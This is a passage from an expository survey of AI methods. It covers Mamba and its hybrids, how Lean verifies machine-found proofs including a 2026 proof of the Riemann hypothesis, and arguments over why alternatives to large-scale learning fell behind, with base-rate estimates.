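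Few other experiments in AI show so directly that a derived formula improved a neural network, but later results made the theory look less necessary. In 2023 Antonio Orvieto and colleagues matched S4 on the same set of long-sequence tests with a simpler layer whose starting values were random within a suitable range. Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta found that ordinary transformers came close to S4 if they were first trained to predict missing parts of each test's own data, which suggests that more training on the data could provide much of the benefit that HiPPO had provided earlier.

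Gu and Dao themselves moved away from the original theory when they released Mamba in December 2023. S4 handles every input the same way, so it can't store a name and ignore the filler around it. In Mamba, B, C and the size of each time step depend on the current input. On a task that required copying out certain symbols scattered among blanks, this change raised accuracy from 18% to 97%. It also broke the mathematical shortcut that had made S4 fast, so Gu and Dao wrote special code for graphics cards. They kept A but simplified it, and random starting values worked as well as those based on theory. With about three billion parameters, Mamba matched transformers twice its size on language tests.

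A fixed-size summary still can't hold an exact copy of a long text. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia measured the consequences in 2024 by training models with eight billion parameters on the same data. The pure Mamba models were worse than a transformer at tasks such as finding a number in a phone book included in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 percentage points on average. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid could generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer.

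Several developers have since released hybrids:

| Hybrid model | Gain reported by its developer |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-H (Nvidia, 2025) | Up to 3 times as fast as transformers of similar size and accuracy |
| Granite 4.0 (IBM, October 2025) | Over 70% less memory for long inputs and many simultaneous users |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia, December 2025) | 3.3 times as much text per second as a Qwen3 model of similar size |
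| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia, March 2026) | Up to 2.2 times as much text per second as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B |

The models in these comparisons differ in more than their layers, so Waleffe and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about what state-space layers contribute. Theory has also regained a little influence. Mamba-3, from 2026, goes back to the original equations for a more accurate way of turning continuous time into steps and for a richer kind of state. With 1.5 billion parameters, it beat the next best design of its type by 0.6 percentage points on average, and a variant of Mamba-3 beat that same design by 1.8.

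State-space layers became part of large-scale learning. Developers use them inside large neural networks, which they train on the same text and in the same way as transformers. The best hybrid models still need some attention layers.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013 (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Its users share a library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can build on.

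Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list of names" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. Suppose the statement is "if P and Q, then Q and P". A proof is a function that takes a proof of "P and Q", splits it into a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the two in the opposite order. Lean works out the type of each piece and finds that the function's type matches the statement. If the author forgets to swap the pieces, the function returns a proof of "P and Q" instead, so the types don't match and Lean rejects the proof.

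Long proofs consist of many such steps, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks all of them. Lean has many other tools that help people write proofs, but mistakes in those tools can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. It applies the same checks to a proof from a professor as to one from a neural network that is usually wrong.

The drawback of formal proofs was the labour of writing them. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, says the formal version of that proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. A similar bottleneck, knowledge acquisition, had held back expert systems and Cyc.

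### How learned models came to write proofs

Logicians had long hoped to automate the search for proofs as well as the checking. According to *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, at the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field. It could solve problems in elementary logic. But the number of possible next steps multiplies at every stage of a proof, and hand-written search rules never came close to matching good mathematicians on difficult problems.

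Learned models changed this by suggesting which steps to try. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the line of work from OpenAI's GPT-f, which wrote proofs for a checker called Metamath, to later systems for Lean. In expert iteration, a common training method, the model attempts many proofs, the checker discards the invalid ones, developers retrain the model on the rest, and the improved model moves on to harder problems. The checker labels the examples almost without error and at little cost, whereas in most fields people have to label them.

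According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on 80 million formal problems, which it produced by using a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean. When AlphaProof met a hard new problem, it generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original. It solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a geometry system, it achieved a silver-medal score.

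Progress after that was fast. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems wrote Lean proofs for all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had translated from the existing mathematics in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, 26 times as many as the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The line count exaggerates the gain because AI-written proofs are very wordy, but the translation still took far less time than the 20 work-years spent on the Kepler proof.

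Learned models can also find proofs without Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and only about 45% came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Lean is most valuable when a mistake would be easy to miss or a proof is too long for anyone to read.

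### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, has not been proved. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and if true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, while a standard formula estimates about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at that size can't be more than about 550, and similar limits hold for all larger numbers.

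On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the right analogous situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

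Nobody could have refereed such a proof by reading it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The communities first checked the statement, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that version. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

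Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo of five theorems, including a broader version of the hypothesis. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no unproved claims filled gaps in the code. A second kernel, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems rest.

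On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it too.

### What the kernel cannot guarantee

The case for trusting Lean had a setback in July 2026, when Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. Ramana Kumar had published the disproof, which he produced with the help of AI. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. An older version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after somebody reduced the problem to a short example.

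In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel does too much, and that storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck is not worth the memory. Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. But two days later, after an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of them. People had gone looking for these errors, so they don't show how often a checker would catch a kernel error in an ordinary proof, but they do show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

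Lean's developers also responded by formally verifying a proof checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes supervising Claude as it built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof doesn't remove every possible source of error, because it assumes that standard set theory is consistent and relies on Lean's official kernel having checked it correctly. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, adds that bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

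A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions that nobody has checked by hand. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

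Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a related problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument to get it accepted. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the company's written proof. The formal proof can still establish the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is right. This objection barely applies to the Riemann proof, which had no written version to mistranslate.

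In this work, a learned system searches for proofs and a logical system verifies them. Lean replaced human referees where proofs are too long to read, and it became a component in the training and use of learned models rather than a competitor to large-scale learning. The original programme in logic also included the search for proofs, which those models have taken over.

People were also certain that the Riemann proof was correct before they understood it. Rubinstein's readable guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It reduces the hypothesis, in classical terms, to thirteen other hypotheses, but it proves none of them outright and still relies on the Lean code for them.

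## Why most of the alternatives fell behind

The approaches that fell behind each had their own problems, such as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in expert systems and the time and memory needed for the kernel matrix in support vector machines. Some researchers think these problems had a common cause. It is easy to fit an explanation to known outcomes, so a better test is whether the explanation also fits evidence from outside these cases.

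### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known explanation. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their programs, which helps at first. Later the programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can hinder further progress. A breakthrough then comes from a competing approach based on search and learning, the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation.

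Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys less than three times as much computing by the end of a three-year project, so adding knowledge looks like the quickest way to make progress. After twenty years it buys about a thousand times as much, and methods that can't use the extra computing fall behind.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 through massive search, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Sutton's other examples are speech recognition and vision, where learned models replaced hand-written knowledge and hand-designed features.

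The chess example is weaker evidence than Go, because Deep Blue judged positions with about 8,000 features that its builders had refined with help from grandmasters. The first version of AlphaGo to beat a top professional had started by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and it beat that version by 100 games to 0. But Go has exact rules, so a program can generate as many practice games as needed, which a hospital can't do with patients.

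### How the error curves cross

A simple statistical model shows how an assumption can help with little data and hurt with a lot. Suppose two learners predict a quantity from n noisy examples, and the noise has a variance of 1. Each parameter that a learner has to estimate then adds about 1/n to its average squared error, not counting the noise itself. One learner has a strong inductive bias and only 2 parameters, but its assumptions are slightly wrong, which leaves an error of 0.04 that no amount of data can remove. The other has 50 parameters and can represent the truth exactly:

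strong bias: 0.04 + 2/n

flexible: 50/n

| Training examples | Strong bias, slightly wrong | Flexible | Strong bias, exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| 1,200 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

With 100 examples, the flexible learner makes about eight times as much error as the learner with a strong but slightly wrong bias, but with 10,000 examples it makes about an eighth as much. Researchers who compare the two on small data sets will accurately report that the strong bias is better, but they will be wrong about which learner does better with more data.

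If the assumption is exactly true, the error is 2/n (last column), and the flexible learner never catches up, although its disadvantage shrinks from 0.48 to less than 0.005. Sutton's pattern therefore depends on the built-in knowledge being wrong or too narrow.

Curves have crossed like this in practice. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks with a Transformer that had almost no built-in assumptions about images. The convolutional networks did better when trained on 1.3 million images, but the Transformer did better with 300 million. In 2023, however, another Google team trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and they matched Transformers trained with a similar amount of computation. The assumption behind convolution seems to be close enough to the truth that it does little harm even at that scale.

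In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs at different sizes, including several types of Transformer and convolutional networks. They found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. A ranking from small experiments is therefore weak evidence about large ones, whether or not it favours a principled alternative.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how fast one such gap grows by comparing Transformers with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, the advantage of a modern Transformer over one without the main improvements made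 since 2017 hardly changed with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. They estimated that better algorithms had made training 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 |
| Training smaller models on more text for the same budget | 3.7 |
| All the other changes together | 2.6 |

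The first two gains grow with scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which suits factors that multiply. The extrapolation is long, since the models tested had at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. But the gap was already widening within the range they tested.

These results support Sutton's view that the ability to use more computation matters more than a head start, but they don't show that scalable ideas are the only kind worth finding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because their computing power was growing. If it had stayed flat, they might have found more ideas that work well with little computation.

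### Where the human knowledge went

Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still building in knowledge, but now did so by designing the network, choosing the training method, and collecting and labelling the data. One network for self-driving cars misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. A developer could fix the error with many more labelled pictures, but Brooks thought that would build in knowledge just as much as writing a rule about colour. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a method uses, including labour and electricity.

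The evidence on data partly supports Brooks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 and public text collections from the same years. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

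Some of that data work is automated, though. The makers of the best recent collections filter the web with a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful selection, and that the main value of better recipes may be in making very large training runs possible. Brooks is right that human effort never disappeared, but choosing a filter for billions of pages differs greatly from writing 30 million rules for Cyc, because the work put into the filter remains useful as the collection grows.

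Sutton has doubts about language models, which many people regard as the best proof of his essay. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in 2025, Sutton said that they use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They scaled as far as the internet allowed, and he thinks its limits will now hold them back.

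This makes the lesson harder to test, because Sutton can credit computation if language models keep improving and blame the human knowledge in them if they stall. His forecast also has no deadline. Developers have begun to combine the two kinds of learning. AlphaProof, for example, learned from its own attempts at proofs, using practice problems from a language model. Sutton objects that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance. But he accepts that prior knowledge and learning don't have to conflict in principle, and he described the lesson to Patel as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history".

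### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues instead that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Most of the components of deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics chips turned out to be very good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

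Sutton treats computation as a single quantity that gets cheaper for everyone. Hooker's account implies that it gets cheaper mainly for ideas that suit the popular chips. If so, one method could succeed and another fail even though both need the same number of operations. A method that seemed to have failed could also revive when a new kind of chip arrives, as neural networks did. The slow capsule networks that Barham and Isard studied may be an example of a method that still lacks a suitable chip.

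A lack of suitable tools doesn't explain well why symbolic AI fell behind, because for years it had better tools than neural networks did. Hooker points out that LISP and Prolog, the favourite programming languages of AI researchers, suited logic and made neural networks awkward to write. Japan's Fifth Generation project even built computers for logic.

Chip speed can't explain the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and Transformers, because they counted operations rather than hours. But Transformers do suit graphics chips better, because they can process all the words of a training text at once. Hardware therefore probably made the Transformer's victory faster and larger than it would otherwise have been.

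Hooker admits that it is hard to find out how an idea would have done on different hardware. One reason is that a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop when she wrote. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers could now shut out other methods. It gives the example of generating text by diffusion, but most text diffusion models are themselves Transformers and run well on the same chips. State-space layers are a better example. Mamba, which uses them, became competitive only after Gu and Dao had written special code for graphics chips. An unusual design can therefore be made to run well on existing chips, but its inventors need rare skills.

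### Gains that do not carry over

Both explanations assume that the alternatives' early advantage was real, but sometimes it may not have been. The inventors of a method usually run the first comparison, and they know how to get the best out of their own design.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, re-created dozens of proposed improvements to the Transformer and trained them all under the same conditions. The standard version had about 223 million parameters. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Of the 51 variants reported, 15 finished with a lower loss than the standard Transformer, some only barely. The useful changes were mostly small adjustments, designs that needed more parameters or more time, or ideas whose inventors had used the same software as Narang and colleagues.

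To test whether poor tuning could explain the weak results, Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the standard model. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations. Six replied, and all said the code was correct.

Narang and colleagues' test included two activation functions, the simple formulas that each unit in a network applies to its input. One of them, SELU, came from a proof that signals would stay within a stable range as they passed through many layers. The inventor of the other, SwiGLU, offered no explanation for its success and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". SELU raised the final loss from 1.838 to 1.948, while SwiGLU lowered it to 1.789 and has since become a standard part of language models. The proof behind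 SELU is correct, but it applies to plainer networks than Transformers, which already have another way of keeping signals stable.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on larger models with 19 other changes, most of them newer. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes gave statistically significant gains after correction for the number of tests. One of the two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 49.2%. Zhao and colleagues did not tune each design separately, so some that failed might have done better with tuning.

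These studies cover small changes to one successful design, and a principled alternative departs from it much further. But the studies show how often a published gain disappears when somebody else runs the test. Capsule networks also lost much of their apparent advantage when Gu and colleagues added a standard component to the rival network.

### AlphaFold and built-in symmetry

Protein structure gives a direct test of a built-in assumption that is certainly true, namely that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. In an equivariant network, rotating the input rotates the output in the same way, so the network never has to learn this fact from examples.

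AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. Its final stage measures where the other amino acids are relative to each one's position and orientation, so rotating the whole protein doesn't change the measurements. An earlier stage also uses geometry, updating its estimate for each pair of amino acids based on the triangles they form with others. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 units apart.

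AlphaFold 3, from 2024, kept the triangles but dropped the rigid bodies and the equivariance. Its diffusion stage works directly on atom coordinates and learns about rotation from randomly rotated and shifted training examples. The team had found that simplifying the final stage of AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only modestly, and they wanted to handle DNA, drugs and other molecules, for which rigid bodies would have been very awkward. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on most kinds of problem, but it lost some reliability. In a test on drug-like molecules, 4.4% of its predictions contained a mirror-image error, in which part of a molecule has the wrong handedness.

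The two versions trained on broadly similar collections of experimental structures, so a large increase in data did not cause this change, although people often cite it as another bitter lesson. The developers also still supplied the knowledge about rotation, but they put it in the training examples instead of the network, as Brooks would have expected.

In 2025 a team at Apple went further with SimpleFold, which has no triangle updates either and came close to AlphaFold 2 on standard tests. SimpleFold could do without this built-in geometry partly because it trained on about nine million structures, most of which were predicted by earlier systems that had it.

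Equivariant models still perform better when data are scarce. In 2022 Simon Batzner and colleagues published NequIP, an equivariant network that predicts the forces on atoms. It beat earlier models with up to a thousand times less training data. This saving matters because each training example can require hours of quantum-mechanical calculation. When Batzner and colleagues switched off most of the equivariant features, the network's error fell more slowly as they added data. The simple model above doesn't capture this difference, because both of its curves fall at the same rate.

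With plenty of data, models with and without built-in assumptions perform more similarly. In 2024, Johann Brehmer and colleagues compared an equivariant Transformer with an ordinary one on simulations of colliding objects. The ordinary model matched the equivariant one in data efficiency after training for long enough on randomly rotated copies of the data. But when both models used the same number of operations, the equivariant model did better at every compute budget tested. A true assumption can therefore remain useful at scale, as the last column of the table of error curves suggests. Developers may still drop it if it makes the software slow or hard to extend.

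### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Explanation with the most support |
|---|---|
| Expert systems and Cyc | Sutton's: people had to add the knowledge by hand, so cheaper computing helped little |
| Fifth Generation project | Sutton's, and a bet on special hardware that ordinary processors soon matched |
| Inductive logic programming | The search grew faster than computing power, and people still had to supply the vocabulary |
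| Kernel methods | Fixed features and the cost of comparing every pair of examples |
| Bayesian program learning and Vicarious's vision system | Crossing error curves: the assumptions suited letters but not photographs |
| Capsule networks | Weak early comparisons and inactive capsules, with unsuitable chips as a further handicap |
| Hierarchical temporal memory | No clear early lead on general tasks, so there is little to explain |

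Sutton's account works best where people coded their own knowledge into the system. It works less well for kernel methods, because a support vector machine contains hardly any human knowledge about its subject. Support vector machines fell behind because their features were fixed, a choice that made the mathematics tractable.

LeCun says theorists make such choices because they prefer to study simple systems and turn to complicated ones only when those become important in practice. He says this is why the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before the theory of optics. Diffusion models are an exception because their theory came first, but that theory did not require developers to use a simpler network.

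## Counting the cases: a base rate and its limits

People can count how often the alternatives fell behind even if they disagree about why. The usual list of challengers has nine entries, from expert systems to hierarchical temporal memory. Bayesian networks belong on it too, because Judea Pearl derived them from probability theory and promoted them as a better way to reason from uncertain evidence. Their main rival in 1988 was hand-written rules rather than large-scale learning, but large-scale learning wasn't the main rival of expert systems either. Leaving Bayesian networks out would also remove one of the more successful cases from the count.

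| Approach | Promise | Date | Best result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Rules can match a specialist's decisions | 1970s | XCON saved its owner over $40 million a year, with its sister systems | Temporary lead, niche |
| Fifth Generation | Logic machines that reason over large bodies of knowledge | 1982 | Working prototype with 512 processors | No lead |
| Cyc | Hand-written common sense, then learning by reading | 1984 | Search tool for clinical studies | No lead |
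| Bayesian networks | Sound reasoning from uncertain evidence | 1988 | Replaced certainty factors | Temporary lead, niche |
| Inductive logic programming | Readable rules from few examples | 1991 | New warning sign for mutagenic compounds | No lead, niche |
| Kernel methods | Accuracy with guarantees | 1992 | Record on handwritten digits in 2002 | Temporary lead, niche |
| Hierarchical temporal memory | General intelligence from one cortical algorithm | 2004 | Narrow first place in detecting anomalies | No general lead, niche, partly absorbed |
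| Vicarious | Brain-inspired vision that needs little data | 2013 | Read words in photographs after training on 300 times fewer images | Temporary lead on a narrow task |
| Bayesian program induction | Human-like learning from one example | 2015 | 3.3% error on unfamiliar characters | Temporary lead, absorbed |
| Capsule networks | Recognition from new viewpoints with less data | 2017 | Beat a standard network on overlapping digits | No lead, small niche |

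Some of these labels are debatable, particularly those for Vicarious and hierarchical temporal memory, whose best results came on narrow tests.

### From cases to a rate

None of the ten gained a lasting lead on the full range of tasks for which its backers promoted it. That doesn't make the chance for the next challenger zero, any more than ten dry days prove that it never rains. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more sensible estimate. With s successes in n cases, it puts the chance of success in the next case at

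(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible success rate p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Nine failures in a row have probability (1 − p)⁹, so they make high values of p much less likely than low ones. The average of p, weighted in this way, is

∫ p(1 − p)⁹ dp / ∫ (1 − p)⁹ dp = (1/110) / (1/10) = 1/11

For the usual nine cases, then, the estimate is about 9%. Adding Bayesian networks lowers it to 1/12, or about 8%.

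The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but several of these are closely related. For example, the Fifth Generation project set out to build machines for running expert systems, and Cyc was meant to overcome the narrowness of expert systems. The ten cases fall into four families, based on logic (four cases), probability (two), learning theory (one), and theories of the brain or of vision (three). If each family counts as one case, the rule gives 1/6, or about 17%, for no successes in four.

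A looser definition of success changes the result much more:

| What counts as success | Nine cases | Ten cases | Four families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting lead | 0 of 9, so 9% | 0 of 10, so 8% | 0 of 4, so 17% |
| Lasting lead or absorbed | 2 of 9, so 27% | 2 of 10, so 25% | 2 of 4, so 50% |
| Lasting or temporary lead | 4 of 9, so 45% | 5 of 10, so 50% | 4 of 4, so 83% |
| Any of these | 5 of 9, so 55% | 6 of 10, so 58% | 4 of 4, so 83% |

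The percentages for families are high partly because a family counts as a success if any one member succeeds. If four logic-based approaches each had an independent one-in-four chance of taking a temporary lead, the chance that at least one would do so is 68%.

The figures in the top row are also uncertain. On Laplace's assumptions, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is above 24% after ten failures, or above 45% after four. The figures also depend on the starting assumption. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a newcomer a 50% chance, which is generous for a method meant to replace the leading one in its field. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. It gives (s + ½) / (n + 1), or about 5% for ten cases and 10% for four families. The record supports only a rough estimate of one in ten for a lasting lead. Temporary leads were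 about five times as common.

### What could make the figure wrong

The biggest problem is that the list consists of rivals to today's leading method, so it couldn't contain a winner. If kernel methods had stayed ahead after 2012, they would now be the leading method, and neural networks would be on the list of failures.

Neural networks could fairly be counted among the challengers. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus traces them to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who wanted to treat networks of nerve cells in rigorous logical terms. By the late 1950s the press was saying that Rosenblatt's machine could do something like thinking, but he lost some of his funding after Minsky and Papert's critique. If we count neural networks as an eleventh challenger, and one that did overtake the incumbent of its day, the estimate rises to 2/13, or about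 15%.

Neural networks also took about 54 years to win, counting from Rosenblatt's first perceptron to AlexNet. Of the ten approaches in the table, only expert systems have had roughly that long, and capsule networks have had nine years. Being behind in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that an approach has failed. But neural networks recovered because computers and data sets grew enormously, and most of the ten have already benefited from that growth.

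Removing the three cases that began as the establishment (expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc) changes the estimate less. That leaves seven cases with no successes, which gives 1/9, or 11%. These seven are not fully independent, because the rise of deep networks after 2012 decided several of them at once.

The list leaves out both failures and successes that have been forgotten. Most unsuccessful ideas disappear after a paper or two, and nobody writes their history. Successful ones can be forgotten when they become ordinary software. Marcus points out that descendants of symbolic AI are used in search engines, traffic navigation and video games, where few people would call them rivals to statistical learning. He also describes the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest to play an old game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program outscored the best deep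 learning entry by about three to one. The table omits that program, which would add another temporary lead. The forgotten failures probably outnumber the forgotten successes, because a method that works tends to attract users, but nobody has counted either group.

The estimate also depends on how broad a promise each approach is judged against. Anyone who judges expert systems only on configuring orders, and Bayesian networks only on causal inference, could call both lasting successes, which would make the estimate 3/12, or 25%. The verdicts in the table are stricter because the backers had promised more.

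Unequal funding is harder to correct for. Researchers tested capsules and inductive logic programming on budgets far smaller than those of today's leading models, but the Fifth Generation project and Cyc were well funded at times when neural network researchers struggled for support. Funders also favor approaches that have produced results, so poor funding is partly an effect of falling behind. The base rate reflects how approaches did with the funding they attracted, and it could understate the chances of one that is well funded from the start.

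### Four claims that are still open

The four claims below are too recent to judge fairly, though at least one of the people making them is well funded. Until there are results, they should count as neither successes nor failures. Counting all four as failures would lower the ten-case estimate from 8% to 1/16, or 6%, while one success and three failures would raise it to 2/16, or 12.5%.

Marcus's June 2026 forecast concerns neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) presents this approach as a remedy for unreliable models. Developers would compress models and reuse symbolic knowledge instead of continually adding computing power. Marcus argued for such hybrids in 2022, when he also suggested that deep learning might already be reaching the limits of scaling. That suggestion failed, since much larger models went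 on to solve far harder problems than the models of 2022 could, but this does not refute his separate case for hybrids.

Whether the forecast has come true depends on what counts as a hybrid. A language model that writes a program and runs it uses symbols, as does one that has Lean check its proofs. If these count, the forecast had come true before June 2026. A more demanding test would compare a language model with and without a symbolic component designed from theory, using the same amount of computation, on work where mistakes have serious consequences. The forecast would pass if the hybrid made clearly fewer mistakes and leading developers still relied on the component several years later.

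LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is the best funded of the four. It raised US$1.03 billion in its first round, according to EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*. In a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that simply scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports his argument that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

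AMI Labs promises systems that understand the physical world, remember, plan, and remain controllable and safe. The systems would use learned world models, known as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), that predict an abstract summary of what a camera will see next. On a windy street, a JEPA can leave the leaves out of the summary and predict only where the cars will be, while a model that predicts every pixel has to guess where each leaf will go.

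There is some early evidence for it. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacked several such models so that each level predicted further ahead than the one below and set a nearer goal for it. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 73% of the time with three levels and 18% with one, and planning took less computation. But three levels did poorly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. The 18% also came from a one-level model of the same general kind, so the experiment does not compare AMI's approach with the large models it is meant to replace.

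Success for AMI could also leave the base rate unchanged. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained JEPA world models with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot, including 15,022 hours of video. As computation increased, prediction errors fell smoothly and planning succeeded more often. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations could solve tasks that involved handling objects. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) treats this as AMI's work, although the researchers did it at Meta. Fitting an 8-billion-parameter transformer to thousands of hours of video is large-scale learning, so if AMI succeeds, one kind of large-scale learning will have replaced another, much as transformers replaced the LSTM.

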